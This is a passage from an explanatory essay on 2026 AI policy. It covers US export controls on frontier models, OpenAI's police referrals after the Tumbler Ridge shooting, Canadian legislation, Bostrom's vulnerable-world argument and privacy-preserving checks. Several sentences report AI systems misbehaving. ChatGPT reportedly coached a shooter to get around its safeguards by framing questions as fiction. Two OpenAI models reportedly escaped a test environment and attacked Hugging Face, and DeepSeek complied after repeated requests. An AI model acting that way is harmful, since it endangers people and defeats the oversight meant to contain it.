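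Congress moved faster than the courts but had less effect. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology. They wanted answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5.

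At a House hearing in July, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Officials can act within hours by sending such a letter, but they don't have to explain their reasons to other departments or the public first.

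### The request to OpenAI

Two days after Legion sued, news emerged that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had not planned to limit the release, but it agreed. On 26 June it gave access to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The public got the model on 9 July.

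OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default (DW). A White House official denied that any such process existed. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing out that Trump's June executive order ruled out compulsory licensing of AI releases.

That is formally correct, because OpenAI received a request, not an order. But the request came 13 days after the Commerce Department shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. A company would find it hard to refuse under those conditions, and its customers would have no order to challenge in court.

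Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export controls. The request to restrict GPT-5.6 weakens that suspicion because it suggests that officials were also worried about cyber capabilities in general, although they treated OpenAI more gently.

### The terms of the withdrawal

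Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. In a passage quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The department kept the power it had claimed and now has a precedent for using it.

Some members of Congress want to put such a power into law. In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during a test, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Amodei also thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided outsiders assess it first and the law guards against favouritism. A statute would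 make the power permanent, but it could set a standard of evidence, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which Anthropic's customers had in June.

Anthropic's commitments may matter more to ordinary users than the 18 days without Fable 5. According to DW, the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, report any malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. The reporting commitment concerns what customers do with the models. Anthropic accepted it in negotiations to get its products back on the market, and Congress never voted on it.

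## Reporting AI users to the police after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Anthropic promised to report malicious activity as part of a deal with the US government. OpenAI was already reporting some users to the police, under criteria it wrote itself. In June 2025, OpenAI decided that one worrying account did not meet those criteria. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town.

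### From a flagged chat to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and do for signs of a violation. It includes classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as threats, and hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known illegal ones.

When the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding chats and looks at the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, have the account banned, or send the case for a deeper investigation. If investigators find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

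Most bans are not reported to the police, and users can appeal them. OpenAI describes no similar way to appeal a police referral. Banks also use software to flag customers for staff to examine, but they see payments rather than what people confide to a chatbot.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some OpenAI employees thought this signaled real danger and wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

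On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

She had evaded her ChatGPT ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. An identity check might have made this harder, though she could still have used another company's chatbot.

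Nobody knows whether a police report would have prevented the attack. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had vividly described to the shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is right, the model should have refused, whatever the company told the police, and refusing may have been a more direct way to reduce the danger.

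### What OpenAI told the Canadian minister

After the press revealed the June decision, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. The justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a reply on 26 February that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer someone to the police even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

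At least some of this work began before the shooting, since the letter says the consultation with experts took place "several months ago". The new promises were a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that Solomon responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying them out. In April, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

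The claim that OpenAI would refer the account today is hard to assess, because anyone applying the criteria now knows what the account's owner did. A fair test would mix the June 2025 file with similar files on users who harmed nobody, give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and count how many they refer.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

Before the change, OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. On 30 October 2026 the company said it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. That pace would mean more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number.

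The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is an estimate from unnamed insiders and the second is the company's own count for a single quarter. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many users or conversations were behind its count, which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests. Still, even if the number of users had doubled, referrals per user would have risen more than tenfold. Looser criteria and better detection probably explain much of the increase.

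OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports as evidence. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

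His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could matter a great deal, because they might show whether he was making up a story with it. The referral may well have saved a child's life, but two examples provide little evidence about the other referrals.

OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to including referral counts by country. The reports would be most useful if they showed what police found when they followed up on referrals.

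### A million false alarms

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. The detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alerts: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is 90 ÷ 1,000,090, or about one in 11,000. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would still leave about 100,000 innocent people flagged, or about 1,100 for each flagged attacker.

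Human reviewers then have to find the 90 attackers among the million alerts. Reading the alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or about 156 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year, which is affordable. Judging them correctly is much harder. If reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged attackers and wrongly report 1% of the other people flagged, the police receive 72 correct reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. For half the reports to be correct, reviewers could wrongly report only about one in 14,000 of those other people.

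Reviewers may not be able to reach such accuracy from the text alone, because a novelist and an attacker can type the same sentences. Police can check whether someone owns a gun or has threatened people before, but a reviewer at OpenAI cannot. That is a good reason to refer some uncertain cases, if officers make quiet enquiries before they visit the user.

These invented figures help in interpreting the real ones. If OpenAI made 800 referrals a year and all 90 detected attackers were among them, about one referral in nine would concern an attacker. That would be a higher rate than in the later French emergency searches, about one in 24 of which produced a terrorism case. The real share of useful referrals could be higher, because OpenAI also reports dangers such as stalking that are far more common than mass shootings, but it could also be much lower, because reviewers will miss some attackers.

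American companies must report child sexual abuse material, which is much easier to detect when software can look for a known file. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079, more than four-fifths of them through hash matching. A match with a known image leaves little to interpret, but companies have no equivalent database of text that reliably identifies a would-be murderer.

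Errors are also common in account bans, which have milder consequences and, unlike a police visit, can be undone. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, more than one in ten of those appealed.

### The dispute over reporting more users

Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia sued the company in California on 21 September, arguing that it should have alerted the police. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) notes that no court has ruled that OpenAI was legally responsible.

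Some OpenAI employees had wanted to report more users to the police long before the lawsuits. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff reviewed around ten cases to settle the criteria for reporting. Investigators pushed to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI has also warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family.

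Mint's account of two of the cases shows how hard it is to decide when to report a user. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a shooting. It did not report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself holding a gun. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence. That does not make the decision right, since a boy with a gun, a map and chosen victims seems clearly to warrant at least a discreet enquiry.

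Critics of mandatory reporting worry about its effect on people much less alarming than the shooter. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that low thresholds could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same standards would presumably spread to emails and text messages. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process and wants companies to publish their rules.

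The comparison with email is only partly convincing. An email normally has a human recipient who can raise the alarm, while a chatbot user may have told nobody else. The chatbot also replies and may encourage the person. But people may confide in a chatbot because no human is listening, and nobody has measured how many would stop if they expected to be reported to the police.

Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what passes through ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada questioned how far the state should compel private companies to work on its behalf. That concern applies less to OpenAI's referrals because they are voluntary. But a company that loosens its criteria two days after ministers threaten a law is acting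 partly under pressure, although OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria earlier.

### Canada's two bills

The Canadian government introduced its Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans.

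Under the bill, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about users, but the bill does not require companies to do so. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. This standard is looser than OpenAI's because it requires only suspicion and the danger need not be imminent. In the example above, loosening the standard slightly could lead to police reports about thousands more innocent people.

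Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, how many notifications they made and which agencies received them. The public version would omit the circumstances of each case and anything that could harm an investigation. This is close to what Geist wanted and much more than OpenAI discloses now.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, would push companies to monitor more. The bill states that companies need not proactively search for harmful content. However, a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who expresses violent intent unless software checks every message for such intent. This check can be done without creating a record or involving a human reader, and Parliament could say so in the bill.

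The bill would probably cover ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* identifies one uncertain part of the definition, the requirement that a system be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code. The federal justice minister's office replied that the code already applies to technology companies.

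As of 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

A separate bill on police access to data would make electronic service providers keep more metadata (records about communications, such as their time and recipient). It would also lower the threshold for police to obtain that metadata, in some cases without a warrant. The Commons has passed the bill, and the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The government justifies the bill partly by citing a wave of extortion threats sent through WhatsApp.

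### Anthropic's old and new wording

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic loosened its rules on disclosing personal data in July 2026. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* let the company give personal data to government authorities as required by law, "in response to their requests for such information or to assist in investigations". The company could also disclose data to third parties if it determined that disclosure was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. The July version requires only a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity.

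Tech Jacks Solutions' *When AI Companies Decide What Law Enforcement Gets* treats this as a new standard that requires only the company's own judgement, not a court order. But the older policy already let Anthropic act on its own judgement when someone's safety was at stake. Anthropic says only that it "added clarity" about sharing data with third parties.

The new wording changes little for threats of violence, but it seems looser for crimes that endanger nobody, because illegal activity is now a sufficient reason for disclosure even when Anthropic is not answering a request or assisting an investigation. Anthropic updated the policy again on 12 September, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

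### How often governments ask

Both companies also publish counts of the requests they receive from governments.

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Account details, such as a name or email address | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content, such as prompts and replies | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the next six months. Of the 309, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 requests for account details, 62 of the 75 for content, and only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for seven of its 20 requests for account details and for both of its content requests. It also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought a court order or other legal authority.

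Requests under US national security powers are harder to count because companies are allowed to report them only in broad ranges. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

The numbers in the table are tiny compared with the companies' user bases, so governments are not yet demanding chatbot records on a large scale. But the table excludes reports the companies make on their own initiative, including OpenAI's 200 referrals. Anthropic publishes its child-safety reports but not the number of users it has reported to the authorities for violence or hacking. It should publish that number too, since it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government.

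## How much monitoring dangerous AI would call for

Identity checks, cloud rules and police referrals all depend on a company between the user and the model. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, no such company is there to monitor its use. The harm monitoring does to an open society therefore depends largely on whether it can be limited to companies and laboratories or would have to cover everyone with a computer.

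### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for near-universal monitoring is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), and nobody can put one back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper's main example is an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

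For small groups, the argument runs like this:

1. If research continues, it may at some point give individuals an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. States cannot at present reliably stop an individual who is secretly preparing an attack.
4. Other defences would fail. Secrets leak, the materials may already be everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.
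5. Only policing that intercepts almost everyone who starts preparing would then prevent disaster, and that may require watching almost everyone.

Bostrom defines a disaster as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether such a technology exists but considers it unreasonable to be confident that none does.

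Bostrom illustrates the necessary policing with a deliberately unsettling scenario. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. The authorities would not need to break encryption, because the tags would record every screen. Countries could not opt out, because if one attack could kill billions, a state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

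Bostrom does not recommend building this system or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and bland. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try a better one. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, and not the monitoring of dissent or petty crime.

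A dangerous recipe could spread online within hours, while a surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might still be safer than one rushed through in a crisis. Britain's experience only modestly supports this. Vivian was planning a wartime register five years before the war, but the police still ended up demanding identity cards over parking offences.

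### How many people could do it

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. How many of them could do it depends on how many people have the skill and materials. The table is based on the assumption that would-be attackers are as likely as anyone else to have both.

| Share of people able to do it | People able | Would-be attackers among them | Share police must stop to leave only one |
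|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 800 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 8 | 87.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 | Not applicable |

If only 80,000 specialists could build the weapon, background checks in their laboratories might be enough, but if anyone could, even near-perfect policing of the whole world would let one attack through. The assumption about ability is too optimistic, since determined people can study or recruit experts. Still, the table shows why a small obstacle, such as a material that is hard to buy, can replace a lot of surveillance. AI could increase the number of people able to build a weapon by supplying the skill they lack.

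The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that nobody had produced data showing that small groups were doing more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or hacking. He also worried that extreme, unlikely cases make a poor basis for policy. His demand for data is reasonable, but a black ball might cause no damage until somebody used it, so a flat trend would offer little reassurance.

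### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working, and much less into controlling who can get a powerful model.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how little a model knows about its user. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask it to summarise a social media profile, then to write a persuasive email. Both requests look like ordinary marketing. A model that refused them would be useless to honest people, so the better defences come later, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. A model could judge intent better if it could read the user's search history, but they oppose this too, because it would expose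 sensitive data to theft. Their example shows how trying to make models safe can become a reason for surveillance.

They also think restrictions would have to keep tightening, much as a pause on training would have to cover ever smaller clusters. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread, and as training costs fall, enforcing them would require what the essay calls "increasingly draconian measures". Restriction also leaves a society relying on a few models, so one stolen file or one flaw can do damage everywhere.

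*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could control nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck that is as hard to get around, though chips come closest. Kapoor and Narayanan think encryption is a better precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some, then gave up most of these controls. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, for instance whether they would ban open-weight models or limit where AI researchers may travel.

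The essay acknowledges the weaknesses of resilience. Early internet worms let teenagers bring down major websites before defences caught up. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly protected, and governments have done little about it. Restricting access might help briefly. The 2025 essay adds that spreading powerful models widely could make a superintelligent AI, if one ever existed, harder to contain.

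Bostrom's strongest reply is that resilience only works when a defence exists. A city cannot recover from a hydrogen bomb the way a hospital can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack. Biology is the more realistic worry, and the two sides largely agree on what to do about it. Kapoor and Narayanan want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Bostrom's more modest proposals include stricter know-your-customer rules for those suppliers and background checks in some laboratories. Both sets of proposals would monitor a fairly small group of buyers and scientists. Resilience therefore includes some identity checks, applied when someone tries to obtain the means of an attack.

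### Who holds the full model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, was more worried about the people exempt from the controls. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that whoever holds a complete model has far more power than a customer allowed only a restricted version. He thought a licensing system would leave complete models with a few companies and officials, and make everyone else eager to steal one or join the groups that had them. If AI became powerful enough, he warned, those groups could dominate whole societies.

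This fear gained some support in June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary decided which hundred or so organisations could use Mythos 5. Howard proposed regulating uses of AI instead, through liability for harm and compulsory disclosure when somebody connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

That remedy rested partly on Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But in 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Kolas recounts. One could call a test a kind of use, but a law that covered only finished products would still have missed the danger. This is a good argument for some oversight inside the laboratories, which would affect very few people.

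### Open-weight models in 2026

Attackers do use AI. Kolas cites an IBM study in which a quarter of malicious data breaches were AI-enabled. "AI-enabled" can cover anything from a better-written phishing email to an automated break-in, so the figure shows little about how much AI contributed. Nothing so far comes close to Bostrom's threshold for disaster.

The spread of these abilities is easier to measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.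 On the networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

The research group Epoch AI has made similar estimates. Its *Open-weight models* (2026) covers hacking ability, and another of its analyses covers models' abilities in general.

| What the testers measured | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---:|
| AISI, hacking | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 |
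| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, general abilities | Average, January–May 2026 | 4 |

The methods differ, so the table cannot show whether the gap is still shrinking. A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the best closed American models. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

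Open models have far weaker protection against misuse. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers repeated the request until it complied. Anyone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse, and no company can ban a user or withdraw the model. Checks on OpenAI's or Anthropic's customers therefore cannot detect a hacker who uses GLM-5.2 on a private machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that restriction delays attackers by only months. But the delay still helps if software companies use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws in that time. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It makes sense to think of identity checks for hacking tools the same way, because they delay attackers without stopping them permanently.

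Fixing a flaw can also create a danger, because software projects often publish the repair in their public code before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An identity check cannot prevent this, because the model is free to download. Delivering updates faster would protect users much more.

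Defenders have the same open models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself while OpenAI's models were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. This is the most serious objection to resilience as a policy, because the organisations that most need it have the least money and staff. But this objection supports paying for their defences at least as strongly as it supports restricting models.

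The short gap also weakens Howard's fear that a few companies would monopolise AI. If anyone can download a model of similar ability within a year, the companies with the best models have only a temporary advantage. The danger of concentrated power would grow if governments succeeded in stopping downloadable models from catching up.

### From the customer to every computer

Suppose that in January a company releases a closed model with a dangerous new ability and limits access with identity checks. If open models are four to seven months behind, one with the same ability appears between May and August. A criminal can then run it on rented chips, and the cloud company sees only that the chips are busy. By the following January, the criminal may need only a good home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or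 less earlier, though this may not hold for long, complicated attacks.

A government could accept this and use the delay to improve defences. It could try to ban the release of open weights, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a ban would need China's cooperation, and it wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Or the government could search people's own machines for banned models.

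That last option would quickly become intrusive. Software can recognise a known illegal image by its digital fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes a model's fingerprint. A scanner would therefore have to examine what the computer was doing, and then what the user was asking it to do, since most people who run an open model are doing nothing wrong. This would be much like the view of every screen that Bostrom describes, but introduced for dangers far smaller than the loss of a city.

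Howard predicted this pressure in 2023, though mainly for training models. Chips for computer games can also train AI, and volunteers could pool theirs over the internet. Howard quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who designed a system for monitoring AI chips and wrote that complete enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Shavit considered this ethically unacceptable, but Howard replied that the rules could not work without such surveillance.

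Howard probably overstated the problem for training. If a million gaming cards each contributed 2×10¹³ useful operations a second, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, but only if they exchanged data as fast as chips in one building. Home internet connections are far slower, and a project with a million volunteers would be hard to keep secret. But one person can run a finished model alone, so the pressure to monitor homes is likely to come more from the use of open models than from their training.

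### Checks that reveal less

A worthwhile check can be designed to limit what the checker learns. Bostrom hoped for "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before a surveillance system operates and each party sees only what it needs. Engineers have worked out parts of this idea, some of which are already in use.

**Zero-knowledge credentials** let people prove a fact about themselves without showing the document behind it. A passport office might sign a digital credential containing someone's name and date of birth, and the person stores it on their phone. When a website requires visitors to be over 18, the phone calculates a proof that it holds a genuine credential with an early enough birth date. The website can verify the proof with the passport office's public key without receiving the name or date of birth.

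*A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) reports that phones can now do these calculations and that private identity companies increasingly offer them. The European Union has introduced an age-checking app that works this way. People still have to show an identity document or a similar credential to set it up, and Kolas argues that hackers can attack that step. A security consultant claimed to have hacked a public version of the app in under two minutes. A fault in the app would not show that the mathematics is wrong, but users depend on the app as well as the mathematics.

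An AI company could use such a credential to confirm that someone is a certified security tester without learning who they are. But the company could not identify the tester to the police if the tester attacked a bank, or know whether the tester had lent the phone to someone else.

**Unlinkable identifiers** would stop organisations from combining their records on a person. An American's Social Security number is the same at the bank, the clinic and the tax office, so anyone who obtains all three databases can match the records. In *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers*, Palakodety (2025) proposed giving each person many identifiers that outsiders cannot connect.

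The person's device creates a set of identifiers and combines them mathematically into one short code, called a commitment. If id₁ to idₙ are the identifiers, the commitment is

C = MerkleRoot(id₁, id₂, …, idₙ)

The function first converts each identifier into a digital fingerprint, then repeatedly combines pairs of fingerprints into new ones until only one remains. With 1,024 identifiers, ten other fingerprints are enough to prove that an identifier belongs to the set. A coordinator publishes summaries of the approved and blocked commitments. When a bank asks for an identifier, the person supplies one with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from an approved, unblocked commitment. The bank does not learn which commitment it comes from, and the coordinator does not learn that the person visited the bank.

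The design is still a proposal. Names, payment details and internet addresses could still connect someone's accounts, and AI is good at finding such connections. The design also makes bans harder to enforce. A company that catches a hacker sees only one identifier, because the proof hides the commitment behind it, so the hacker can return under a new one. The Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded a ban with a second account. Preventing this without collecting names would require limiting each person to one identifier per company, which would give up some of the privacy.

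**Chips that attest to their work** could help inspectors monitor AI training without reading a developer's data. Cloud companies already offer chips that can sign a statement about which software they have loaded, but the statement does not show whether that software is training a forbidden model. In Shavit's proposal, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run to check against the fingerprints.

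Nobody has deployed that system at scale. It would still disclose who trained something, when, and on roughly how many chips. Parts of the inspection might also expose trade secrets unless done on equipment both sides trusted. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. The proposal makes most sense for large data centres, where inspectors can also count the chips and see whether any are missing from the records.

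**Customers could hold the logs** of their own AI use. One example is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a storage option that Anthropic plans for its cybersecurity programme. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join the programme until that option is available. Logs held by customers would leave less for thieves to steal in one place. They might also force an investigator to approach the customer, who could then object in court. Mitch Miller had no chance to do so before his banks handed over his records.

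A dishonest customer could delete the evidence in the logs. The customer could send a fingerprint of each day's log to an outside party, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents, but a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted log. The AI company also still needs some access to the logs to notice misuse, so the privacy gained depends on how often the company may look at them and whether the customer finds out when it does.

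**Access logs that citizens can read** let them scrutinise some of what officials do. Estonia's "data tracker" already lets citizens see who has looked at their personal data, when and why, according to Larkin and DiResta. An official who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity risks being caught by the neighbour, who has a much stronger reason to check than an auditor does.

The tracker does not reduce how much the state collects, and a thief who copies a whole database may leave no entry in its log. Police also have good reason to hide searches during an investigation, so any such system needs exceptions or delays, which officials can stretch. The log must also record every kind of search. For years the FBI did not count its filtering of Americans' messages because it did not treat the filtering as a search, and a citizen reading a log with the same gap would have seen nothing unusual.
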